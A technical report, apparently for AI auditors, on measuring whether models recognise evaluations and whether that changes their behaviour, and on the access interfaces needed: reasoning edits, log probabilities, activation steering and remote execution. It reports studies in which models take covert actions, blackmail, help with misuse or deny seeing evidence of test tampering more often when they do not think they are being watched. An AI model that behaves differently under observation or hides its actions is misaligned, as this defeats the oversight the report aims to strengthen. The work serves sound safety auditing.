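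When an auditor deletes a sentence, the model often writes the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore regenerated the text repeatedly until the idea was absent from the rest of the reasoning, and only then measured the effect. By this measure, statements about self-preservation had almost no influence on blackmail, though someone who had only read the transcripts could easily have blamed them. Sentences that formed a plan had more influence.

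They also moved reasoning between prompts, which they compare to activation patching. A model answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as that a professor favoured answer B. They selected 40 chains of thought that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and pasted the opening sentences of each after the same question without the hint. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. So written reasoning can pass on a hint's influence without a reader noticing.

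### The o3 experiment

Apollo Research and OpenAI used edits of this kind to test whether reasoning about being evaluated changes behaviour. The model was OpenAI's o3, and the outcome was the rate of covert actions, in which a model hides what it is doing. They edited o3's reasoning in both directions. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) gives the results:

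| Edit to o3's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove reasoning about being evaluated | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Insert reasoning about being evaluated | 24.5% | 18.6% |

The starting rates differ, presumably because remarks could be removed only from runs that mentioned a test. If so, removing them made these runs about as bad as the runs that never mentioned a test. Inserting remarks closed only about half of the gap in the other direction, which would fit Macar and colleagues' finding that sentences from outside have weaker effects.

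The experiment shows that o3's written remarks about being tested affected its behaviour, but o3 may still have recognised the test after those remarks were removed. If so, even the 24.2% rate could be lower than the rate in ordinary use.

Results for other models are mixed. Heidari and colleagues cite Aranguri and Bloom (2026), who found that written test awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark. They also cite Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), who found only a limited effect on benchmark behaviour in open reasoning models. An auditor can't assume that the o3 result applies to another model and would have to repeat the experiment.

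### Why an ordinary interface is not enough

Auditors cannot repeat it on most commercial models because the interface doesn't expose the reasoning. OpenAI returns no reasoning text for its current models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers can pass earlier reasoning back to the model, but only in a form they cannot read.

Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that the interface for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the request fails or, if the customer prefers, the model answers without the block. So an auditor cannot change an earlier fact in a conversation while holding the model's reasoning fixed. The auditor can still start two fresh conversations with matched prompts.

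Anthropic introduced the check to prevent distillation, or training another model on Claude's outputs. Users could get Claude to print the reasoning inside an encrypted block by editing the text before it. Distillation is a real commercial concern, but the check also blocks a legitimate experiment.

To repeat the o3 experiment, an auditor needs an interface that returns the raw chain of thought, accepts an edited version and has the model continue from the edit. It must allow many continuations from the same point, with the same model version and settings. If the model is working as an agent, its files and tools must also be restored to their state at that point. None of this exposes the model's activations. An access agreement has to list these capabilities explicitly, because permission to view reasoning does not include permission to edit it.

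### What token probabilities add

Each of these experiments compares rates, and estimating a rate by sampling takes many runs. If a behaviour has probability p and the auditor samples n independent runs, the standard error of the estimate is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs and the auditor wants a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. The number of runs needed is

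n = p(1 − p) / SE² = (0.01 × 0.99) / 0.002² = 2,475

or about 2,500. Measuring the effect of an edit takes more, because the auditor has to estimate two rates and both have errors. If both rates are near 1%, a standard error of 0.2 points on the difference takes about 4,950 runs with the edit and as many without it. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, estimating the rate alone with the same relative precision takes about 250,000.

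If the behaviour is a single token, the auditor can read its probability directly instead of estimating it from thousands of runs. Suppose a model has to answer "yes" or "no" immediately. One pass through the model gives the probability of "no" for that prompt, with no sampling error. A second pass on an edited prompt gives the new probability, and the difference between the two is the effect of the edit.

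Most interfaces that provide probabilities return their logarithms, called log probabilities. These usually work as well as logits for this purpose, because at temperature 1 the difference between two tokens' log probabilities equals the difference between their logits, the measure used in activation patching. The auditor only needs the interface to report both tokens. Log probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, which gives developers a reason to withhold them.

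Auditors can also calculate the probability a model assigns to a fixed sentence. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains that a single call can give the model's prediction at every position of a text. Multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's successive tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence.

In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri measured how close a model is to remarking on a test. Aranguri inserted "The user might be testing" at each sentence boundary in Kimi K2.5's reasoning and calculated the probability that Kimi would have written it. With one run per prompt, this score separated safety-test prompts from real user requests with an AUROC of 0.79. Looking for actual remarks about testing reached only 0.75, even with 100 runs per prompt. The score reached 0.74 before Kimi had written any reasoning.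 An auditor would need permission to insert text into the chain of thought and to see probabilities there. The interface specification in Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026) lists an option to include log probabilities for the model's messages, but not for its reasoning.

### When one probability is not enough

Models that reason before answering limit the savings. In another experiment by Aditya and Gerson, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 found a note, apparently from an earlier copy of itself, admitting to having tampered with a test. It then had to answer yes or no to whether it had seen anything suspicious. R1 wrote its reasoning first, so the probability of "no" is an average over all the chains of thought c it might have written:

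P(no) = Σ_c P(c) × P(no | c)

Reading the last token's probability gives P(no | c) for one chain, but the auditor still has to sample many chains to estimate the average. If each chain nearly determines the answer, P(no | c) is always close to 0 or 1, and reading it barely reduces the number of chains needed. Sampling was enough in this case because the effect was large. R1 answered "no" in 46.9% of runs, but in only 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead.

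Long agent runs are even harder to test. A coding agent can sabotage a program in countless ways over hundreds of steps, and its next step depends on what its tools return. No single token or sentence stands for "sabotage", and the probability of any one transcript is tiny and not useful to the auditor. The auditor has to run the agent many times and judge each run. Probabilities can help only at chosen points, such as when the agent decides whether to report a mistake.

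Exact probabilities for one prompt also don't show how often a behaviour occurs across all prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) considers a model that always picks its most likely token, so all the randomness comes from the input. If the probability of a bad output is far below 1/n, then n sampled inputs will almost always show none, whether that probability is one in 10¹⁰ or one in 10²⁰. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of the bad behaviour for each query separately, then use the highest values to predict what will happen with up to 1,000 times as many queries. When the behaviour is a short, fixed output, token probabilities reduce the compute needed to estimate its probability for each query.

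### Raw reasoning, earlier versions and versions that refuse less

Reading the raw chain of thought is useful even if auditors aren't allowed to edit it. Charnock and colleagues note that reading it helps auditors distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is refusing or holding back. Aditya and Gerson read it to form hypotheses, which they then tested by changing prompts.

An auditor can also compare the released model with a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. If the helpful-only version completes a dangerous task that the released model refuses, the released model probably has the ability too. The comparison measures the overall effect of refusal training but cannot identify what that training changed inside the model. Apollo Research counts access to helpful-only versions among the minimum requirements for auditors, along with the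 raw chain of thought and fine-tuning, because safety training may suppress a tendency without removing it.

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, can show when a behaviour appeared. Heidari and colleagues compared four stages of Olmo 3, an open model family whose checkpoints are public. In the larger model, the share of answers with any sign of test awareness was 0.9% before fine-tuning, 3.4% after training on example answers, and 6.1% in the final reasoning version. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) also saw a rise after training on example answers, but then a fall during training on preferences between answers. The larger model in Heidari and colleagues' study did not show that fall.

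A difference in behavior between checkpoints narrows the cause to a stage of training. To find out which data or rewards were responsible, someone has to retrain the model with the suspected data or rewards changed. Audit results from an early checkpoint also may not apply to the released model, because the two may behave differently.

### Recognition that leaves no words

All of these methods have trouble with a model that recognises a test without mentioning it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints to Python code more often in tests than in ordinary use. They regenerated the reasoning until no detectable remark about testing remained. The models still added type hints more often in tests, by 7 percentage points in the main model and 65 in a smaller one. The o3 edits could likewise have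 left the model's recognition of the test intact.

It is unclear how common this is. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness*, which also studies models trained to use type hints in tests, found that they normally verbalised nearly all of their awareness. Substantial unspoken awareness appeared when the models had to answer without reasoning. But both studies used models with a planted behaviour, and an auditor cannot tell from text which study's models a commercial model resembles. In Heidari and colleagues' six models, the internal signal of test recognition poorly predicted which individual answers would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19.

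If a model silently recognises both of two matched prompts as tests, comparing its responses only measures how it behaves in tests. Token probabilities make that estimate more precise, but it still doesn't measure behaviour in real use. Aranguri's score can detect a remark that the model nearly made, but only if the model has some tendency to make such remarks. When two checkpoints differ in how well they recognise tests, a difference in their behaviour may reflect that rather than a difference in what they would do in real use.

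A text-only auditor can try to make the test less recognisable. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated test awareness even in capable models. An auditor could make the same edit through any chat interface. But if the model had never mentioned the test, the auditor could not check directly from its text whether the edit had worked.

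## Interfaces for reading and changing activations

An auditor who makes a test more realistic can look in the model's activations for signs that the model still recognises it as a test. The auditor can then change those activations to find out whether the recognition affects behaviour. With a closed model, both steps go through an interface that the developer controls, so the auditor can run only the experiments that the interface supports.

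### A request, step by step

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a small experiment at Anthropic that shows what an interface for reading and changing activations has to do. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a rule that rewarded even numbers, then asked for a random odd number. Opus always gave an odd number without the rule, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers found that the model strongly encoded the rule at one token, its closing bracket, so they changed the activation there.

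An auditor could run the same experiment on a closed model through an interface that supports these steps:

1. Name the exact model version and send the full text, including the system prompt. The host returns the numbered tokens, so the auditor can find the bracket.
2. Name a layer and the bracket's position, and receive the activation as a list of numbers.
3. Build a vector from it, or supply a ready-made one.
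4. Send the text again with the vector, layer, position and strength, and say whether to add the vector, overwrite the activation with it or remove whatever the activation holds along it.
5. Receive the answer, the logits or the activations at later layers, and compare them with an unchanged run and with runs that use control vectors.

For the third step, the researchers used a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one turns an activation into a written description and the other turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for reconstructing the original activation accurately. The researchers edited the description to present even numbers as penalised instead of rewarded. They then reconstructed an activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and used the difference as their vector. Adding this vector raised the share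 of odd answers more than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

Returning raw activations takes a lot of data. In Llama-3.3-70B, each activation in the residual stream has 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number and 80 layers, that comes to

8,192 × 2 × 80 ≈ 1.3 million bytes per token

or about 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 1,000 tokens. The host can avoid most of this traffic by averaging activations itself, or by returning only a score along a direction that the auditor supplies.

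Auditors also need to choose which tokens and layers a change applies to, from one token at one layer, as in the experiment with odd numbers, to every token of a long task at every layer.

### Three designs

A read-only interface supports only the first two steps. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) did everything such an interface allows, using the open Llama-3.3-70B. They recorded activations at all 80 layers for prompts about testing and about deployment, and built a probe from the average difference between the two sets at each layer. They also checked that random directions, prompt length and special characters separated tests from real use less well than the probe did.

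They then scored four sets of prompts that researchers use to test models for deception. The probe classed 37% of the prompts in one set as tests, and 81% to 100% in each of the other three. An auditor could use this result to find tests that look artificial and rewrite them. It doesn't show whether Llama would have behaved differently if it had taken those prompts for real use.

With a fixed menu, the developer prepares the vectors and the auditor switches them on or off. The auditor could run any test twice, with and without a vector that suppresses evaluation awareness, and compare the answers without seeing any activations. The developer can also fix the layer and the strength, but a poor choice of either could spoil the experiment. When Heidari and colleagues steered Olmo 3 and Qwen3 models, the effect depended on the layer, and at some combinations of layer and strength Qwen3-32B returned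 empty responses.

The most flexible design lets auditors specify their own vectors, either as lists of numbers or as pairs of prompts from which the host computes the difference in activations.

| Design | What the auditor can test | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Whether activations differ between tests and real use, and whether the difference predicts behaviour | Whether the difference causes the behaviour |
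| Fixed menu | Whether suppressing the developer's vector changes behaviour on the auditor's own tests | Whether the vector matches its label, and whether another would have a larger effect |
| Auditor's vectors, with read access | Whether a chosen representation affects behaviour, whether control vectors do the same, and whether the recognition is really gone | Whether other mechanisms also produce the behaviour |

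### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude

Anthropic's own researchers can choose any vector. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, they report how the model behaved when they suppressed its representation of being tested. They built four vectors by subtracting activations on matched prompts:

- *Evaluation awareness* came from a variety of system prompts that indicated either a test or real use.
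- A variant used the same system prompts followed by a generic user message, with the activation taken at the last token.
- *Testing vs. conversation* came from two sentences, one about an AI undergoing testing through a simulated conversation and one about an AI having a conversation.
- *Fiction vs. real* came from one sentence announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real scenario.

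The researchers steered the model against one vector at a time at every layer. On their scale, a strength of 1.0 equals the average length of the activations in the model's middle layer. They used 0.1, roughly the highest strength that kept garbled or odd text negligible. For controls, they built vectors from unrelated sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. These controls are a stricter comparison than vectors of random numbers because they also come from the model's own activations, although Anthropic calls them random.

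The main measure was an automated behavioural audit, in which another model put Claude through many scenarios and graded the transcripts. Only the testing-vs.-conversation vector had much effect. It reduced remarks about being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly by making Opus 4.6 more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful system prompts. The steered model misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 normally did, but less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

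In other tests, misbehaviour stayed near zero in scenarios about blackmail, framing someone for a crime and sabotaging research, even where remarks about testing became much rarer. Accuracy on two sets of biology questions did not change, so the researchers found no sign that Opus 4.6 was hiding knowledge.

The blackmail result is weaker than it looks because steering did not eliminate the model's awareness that it was being tested. The researchers checked 50 random tokens per response with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle detected unspoken test awareness in a very high share of responses before steering and in a much lower but still fairly high share afterward, even though spoken awareness had almost disappeared. An auditor who could read only the text would have concluded that the suppression had worked.

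Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase in misuse. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with harm in real use than in tests, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the same suspicion would also protect against misuse in real use. An auditor could distinguish between these by suppressing the vector on realistic harmful requests that the model does not believe are tests. If refusals fall there too, the vector affects more than the belief about being tested. Removing only the activation's component along the vector would suit this experiment better than subtracting a fixed amount, which changes the activation even when the representation is absent.

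Anthropic repeated the work on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with the same steering strength and kind of controls but three new vectors. The first contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that do not. The second concerned whether anyone was monitoring the outputs, and the third, agents that behave differently when observed. Suppressing these vectors again reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. The steered model still misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 did without steering. Deception scores rose slightly on average, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Anthropic is inconsistent about which vectors mattered. It first attributes the increase to all three, then describes the effects of "the other" vectors as more modest or not significant.

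A steered model might also notice the steering and take it as evidence of a test. *Steering Awareness* describes training seven open models to detect injected vectors, with up to 95.5% success on new concepts and no false alarms on unsteered runs. The models needed this special training to detect the vectors, and it made them easier to steer on a set of factual questions. There is no evidence that Claude noticed Anthropic's vectors. If Claude had reacted simply to being steered, the sentences about trains should have had a similar effect.

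### Counting what the model does not mention

Published figures for unspoken awareness of being evaluated use different denominators. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic first removed audit transcripts in which the scenario or system prompt mentioned evaluation. It then applied an activation verbaliser, the half of a natural language autoencoder that writes descriptions, at the start of each of Claude's turns. It found no awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and awareness in 7.6%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, reports unspoken awareness in 6.5% of turns and spoken awareness in 0.8%. The remaining 0.3 points of the 7.6% are probably turns that showed both.

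As a check, Anthropic applied the same method to about 2,700 turns of its own staff's coding sessions and found unspoken awareness in seven (0.3%). It warns that false alarms could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes. The choice of unit affects the measured rate even more. When conversations are counted instead of turns, 28.7% of those in the audits showed unspoken awareness.

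The later figure of 16% is for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports it for a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. Claude never mentioned being tested in those transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the whole transcript as aware if the description of any one token showed awareness. With that rule, a low rate per token can produce a high rate per transcript. If tokens were independent, a rate of 0.35% per token would be enough:

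1 − (1 − 0.0035)⁵⁰ ≈ 16%

| Figure | Model | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% unspoken, 0.8% spoken | Mythos Preview | Turns in filtered audit transcripts |
| 28.7% unspoken | Mythos Preview | Separate conversations within the audits |
| 0.3% unspoken | Mythos Preview | About 2,700 turns of internal coding work |
| 16% unspoken | Opus 4.6 | Transcripts of the destructive-coding test |
| 26% by internal signs | Opus 4.6 | Problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified |

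The 6.5% and 16% figures differ in model, test and unit, so the rise from one to the other is not a trend. Apollo Research cites them one after the other without noting these differences.

Even within one study, the rates are useful only for comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. On the blackmail test, their method found less awareness than the model openly expressed, because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage. But on six evaluations, measured awareness rose when they steered Opus 4.6 towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away, including on two where the model never mentioned being tested.

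### Newer models

Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 with the three vectors from Mythos Preview. Suppression increased deception and important omissions slightly more than in earlier models, though Anthropic still considered the effect modest. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors and that its internal representations largely separated tests from real use. Anthropic again found only modest effects on behaviour.

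Less is public about how evaluation awareness affects the newest models' behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means that an investigator with interpretability tools found internal signs of awareness and a judge model connected them to a concrete choice that Mythos made. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. The objection seems right, because a judge that connects an internal sign to a choice is interpreting a correlation. A steering experiment would test whether the awareness influenced the choice.

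### What an outsider would need

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 and recommended a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness. To repeat Anthropic's steering experiment, an external auditor would need:

- the model version that Anthropic tested, which for Mythos Preview was an early one
- control over the exact prompt, including the system prompt and its last token
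- residual stream activations at every layer for the auditor's own pairs of prompts, or a host that computes and stores the differences
- the average length of activations in the middle layer, to set the same strength
- permission to add any vector at all layers at once, including controls, with a continuous strength setting
- steering that stays on through long conversations and tool use
- the raw chain of thought, to count remarks about testing
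- a way to measure unspoken awareness, such as the developer's activation oracle
- the audit scenarios and grading instructions, or permission to use others

None of this requires gradients, training or a copy of the weights. An auditor would need those only to build a natural language autoencoder independently, since both of its halves start as copies of the model under study. A simple probe would be easier to build, but Anthropic found its own probe for Mythos Preview noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser.

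An interface that offers only the developer's vectors would lack the most important feature, which is letting auditors supply their own. If Anthropic had offered outsiders only the fiction-vs.-real vector for Opus 4.6, an auditor would have run the tests correctly and reported that suppressing evaluation awareness made little difference. With the testing-vs.-conversation vector, the same auditor would have reported a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour. Whoever chooses the vector therefore strongly influences the result, even without intending to mislead.

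The choice of vector also affects comparisons between models. Anthropic used different vectors for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so a smaller effect in one model could reflect a weaker vector rather than a more consistent model. An auditor who controls the vectors can build several from independent prompts and check whether they give similar results. With read access, the auditor can also check whether each vector reduces the recognition.

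### The proposal for steerable endpoints

In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI proposed a minimum standard of access for auditors that includes intermediate activations, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought. They also asked for steerable endpoints, which are interfaces to a model with steering built in. A developer that suppresses evaluation awareness in its own tests would have to give external auditors an equivalent function. They separately recommended access parity, which means giving outsiders access equivalent to that of the developer's own testers.

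Auditors with access to activations and a steerable endpoint might still be unable to run the full experiment. They could read activations and compute their own vectors, but the endpoint might accept only the developer's. A strict reading of access parity would require it to accept the auditors' vectors too, since Anthropic's researchers chose theirs freely. The duty to provide steering also applies only to developers that already use it, so a company could avoid the duty by never running steering tests.

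Cost is a reasonable objection. Every vector and every control needs its own set of runs. Anthropic's ordinary audits of Opus 4.6 covered about 2,400 investigations. Repeating them for an unsteered baseline, four vectors and, say, three controls would take

2,400 × (1 + 4 + 3) = 19,200 investigations

before any follow-up. Smaller samples would do for large effects, but the effects in Claude were modest. Reading unspoken awareness adds to the bill, because a natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes.

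*Behold Mythos!* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, which lists steering vectors among the methods for limiting the model's help with building highly capable AI. Anthropic applied these limits to live requests without notifying users, and has since modified the policy. A developer that can steer a commercial model in this way should be able to offer auditors a fixed set of steering vectors, despite the objection that servers built to answer many customers at once are not built to change activations for one of them. Accepting arbitrary vectors, returning activations and keeping experiments reproducible would take further work.

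Developers also have secrets to protect, and raw activations expose far more of the model than text does. Apollo Research and AVERI suggest that sensitive work could take place in protected, isolated environments, but leave the technical details to later research. The design of the interface can also limit exposure. A menu that returns only text reveals neither the vectors nor the activations, and a host that builds vectors from the auditor's prompts doesn't have to share their values.

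Steerable endpoints can also be misused. The vector that made Opus 4.6 seem less aware of tests also made it more willing to help with harm, so anyone with access to such an endpoint could weaken the model's safeguards. This is a good reason to restrict the endpoint to vetted auditors and log its use, but not to withhold it from them.

We found no public documentation of a developer offering outside auditors an interface of this kind for a closed frontier model, though private arrangements may exist. Recent evaluations relied on more familiar kinds of access. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, METR (2026) had API access with visible reasoning for 10 business days, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic staff member. METR's November summary for Mythos 5.2 (2026) lists API access and some information from Anthropic. Neither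 evaluation set out to explain evaluation awareness, so the fact that neither mentions activations is not evidence that Anthropic refused access to them.

Outside researchers can practise on open models in the meantime. Anthropic has released its code for training natural language autoencoders, along with trained autoencoders for several of these models. The interpretability site Neuronpedia hosts a public demonstration.

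## Running the auditor's experiments on the developer's servers

With remote execution, the auditor writes the experiment as a program instead of choosing from a fixed set of requests. The host runs the program on the servers that hold the model and returns only the results the auditor has marked. NNsight is a Python library for writing such programs. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation funds, runs them on large open models. NDIF doesn't serve closed models, but a developer could copy most of its design.

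### From program to result

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built both, give a short program for activation patching in Llama-3.1-8B. It takes the prompts "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of" and copies one layer's activation from the last token of "Colosseum" to the last token of "Louvre". The model's answer to the Louvre prompt changes from "Paris" to "Rome". If the auditor switches on remote execution, the same program runs as follows:

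1. The auditor's computer downloads an outline of the model, with the names and sizes of its layers but no weights.
2. NNsight records each operation in the program as a node in a graph, without running it. Some links in the graph carry values out of the model (here, the Colosseum activation) and others carry values back in.
3. NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF, where it joins the queue for that model.
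4. NDIF splits a large model into shards on different GPUs. The first shard receives the graph and passes it to the others, and each computes its slice of the model. If the auditor's operation needs an activation that several shards hold in pieces, NDIF assembles the pieces, applies the operation and splits the result up again.
5. The first shard collects the values that the auditor marked for saving, and the auditor's computer downloads them. NDIF discards the rest.

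The graph cannot contain loops, so an auditor can't use a later layer's activation to change an earlier layer in the same run. The auditor can use it in a second run, though. NNsight can bundle several runs into one request and pass values between them on the server, so an auditor can patch activations without seeing them.

The auditor can also compute the logit difference on the server and download only that number. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, an older system that sends activations to the user's computer for editing and then back. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text generation, but NDIF was much faster at patching.

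### Operations, models and speed

NNsight supports all 217 basic operations of PyTorch, the library most researchers use to write neural networks. Auditors can use it to read and write activations, compute gradients and train small additions to a model, such as a probe or an adapter (extra weights that change the model's behaviour). It therefore supports every intervention described so far, including trained interchange interventions, without giving the auditor a copy of the model.

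The choice of models is more limited. In June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed Llama 3.1 70B and 8B as "hot" and two larger models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, as "warm", which presumably means NDIF has to load them first. An April copy of NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* showed a different selection, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B and an image generator. NDIF has one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four older A40s each. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, researchers and students with a US affiliation or collaborator can use NDIF for free.

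Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured the time, in seconds, to set up a model and to patch one batch of 32 prompts, on their own cluster and through NDIF:

| Model | Set-up, own cluster | Set-up, NDIF | Patching, own cluster | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| OPT-66B | 23.7 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

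NDIF saves time on set-up because it has already loaded the model, but each patch takes longer. For Llama 3.1 70B, NDIF saves 42.9 seconds at the start and loses about 0.38 seconds per batch, so an auditor with a suitable cluster would break even after

42.9 / 0.38 ≈ 113 batches

An auditor of a closed model has no such cluster as an alternative, so a delay of less than a second per batch hardly matters. Waiting for other users' requests could matter more. In a test with 1 to 100 simultaneous users of an 8-billion-parameter model, NDIF ran requests one after another, so the median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users.

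### What a closed model would need

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to serve closed models this way. NDIF, however, serves open models, which have no secret weights to protect, so its present safeguards are meant mainly to stop users from interfering with one another. It undoes each user's changes after a run and gives users a copy of the weights to work with, so nobody can alter the shared model.

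A developer would first have to decide which operations to permit. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' design, the host receives a graph of operations and could check each one against a list of permitted operations before running anything. Later versions of NNsight run the auditor's Python code itself, in a separate thread that waits for each activation to become available. This makes programs easier to write, since ordinary loops and conditions work, but arbitrary code is much harder to check than a graph of operations. Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool for experiments on large models, also runs arbitrary code, so for safety each user needs a separate copy of the model, which is expensive.

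Even a short list of permitted operations does not protect the weights. Many parts of a model simply multiply an input x by a matrix of weights W. Suppose the auditor sets x to the vector eⱼ, which is 1 at position j and 0 everywhere else. The output is then

W eⱼ = column j of W

An auditor who can set a weight matrix's input and read its output can copy the matrix one column at a time. Any useful list of permitted operations includes both, so the host also has to limit how much data leaves the servers.

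In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024), David Bau, one of NDIF's creators, proposes contracts that forbid extracting the weights, backed by a cap on outgoing data. With a low enough cap, stealing a very large model would take the combined bandwidth of all users for months or years, and an attentive host would notice. Honest auditors would lose little, because they can do most of their calculations on the server. The cap has to cover every route out, including text that a program prints, which NDIF returns to the user as log messages. (How low the cap should be depends on what each kind of output reveals, which comes later.)

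Developers also need to keep auditors' experiments away from customers. A steering vector applied to a customer's conversation by mistake could weaken the model's safeguards. The simplest protection is to give auditors a separate copy of the model on separate machines. That costs more, and the auditor then has to trust that the copy matches the model customers use.

The host would also keep a log of who ran what, so it could investigate a suspected theft. But a detailed log would record the auditor's tests, which the auditor may want to keep secret.

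### Interventions at production speed

Commercial servers combine requests from many users into one batch and split the model across many GPUs. Most research tools build on simpler software that doesn't do this efficiently, so developers can reasonably object that these tools are too slow for their largest models. Two recent tools largely solve this problem for open models.

*vLLM-Lens*, whose code appears in a UK government repository, lets users read and steer a model's activations in vLLM, a widely used system for serving language models. It tracks which tokens in a batch belong to which request, so it can steer one request without affecting the others. In a test with a 30-billion-parameter model, extracting one layer's activations for every token of 1,000 answers took about 20% longer than running vLLM alone, and about an eighth of the time the standard research library needed. Running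 three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, took under four and a half minutes on four machines with four GPUs each.

The main drawback of vLLM-Lens is that it works only on the residual stream, so an auditor cannot use it unmodified to patch individual attention heads. Neuronpedia has released a tool with more options, interp-engine, which can read and write at 34 standard points in a model while generating text at close to production speed (Lin, 2026, *Introducing: interp-engine*).

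Frontier developers use their own serving systems, which may be harder to adapt. But for a developer that already runs interpretability experiments on its own models, most of the remaining work is in security.

### What each side has to take on trust

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that most proposals for secure audits protect only the developer. Let P_D and P_A be what the developer and the auditor each want to keep private, and R_D and R_A what each needs from the other. There is a mutual privacy problem if both overlaps contain something:

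P_D ∩ R_A ≠ ∅ and P_A ∩ R_D ≠ ∅

An auditor running interventions remotely needs activations that the developer wants to protect. The developer also needs to know that the auditor's program isn't being used to steal the model. The easiest way to check is to read the program, but that could expose prompts and vectors that the auditor wants to protect.

Bucknall and colleagues count assurances as information too, such as the assurance that what the auditor received is accurate. That assurance matters a great deal when the developer runs the auditor's experiment, because the auditor sees neither the model nor the run.

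### Is it the deployed model?

A developer could serve one version of a model to the auditor and another to customers, and it has some incentive to do so, since the version that does best in an audit may not be the one that sells best. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version a unique identifier that reveals nothing about its design, so that auditors can tell whether two results concern the same model. This would take little effort and would help with accidental mix-ups, but the auditor would still have to trust the developer to attach the right identifier.

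A server built for experiments may well differ from the production servers by mistake. It may store the weights at a different numerical precision, leave out a safety filter or run an earlier snapshot (Anthropic, for example, steered an early version of Claude Mythos Preview). An agreement should therefore specify the system prompt, filters and sampling settings as well as the weights.

An auditor can test whether the audit server and the public interface run the same model by sending both the same prompts and comparing token probabilities, or many sampled answers if the public interface doesn't return probabilities. The public prompts should come from ordinary customer accounts, because a developer that recognises the auditor's account could route its traffic to the audited version.

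The activations are harder to check, because the auditor has nothing public to compare them with. But the later layers depend on the text only through the residual stream, which allows one test. The auditor saves the residual stream at some layer for every token of one prompt, then writes it into the same layer during a run on another prompt with the same number of tokens. The next-token probabilities should match those for the first prompt. If they don't, the host has returned the wrong activations or inserted them in the wrong place.

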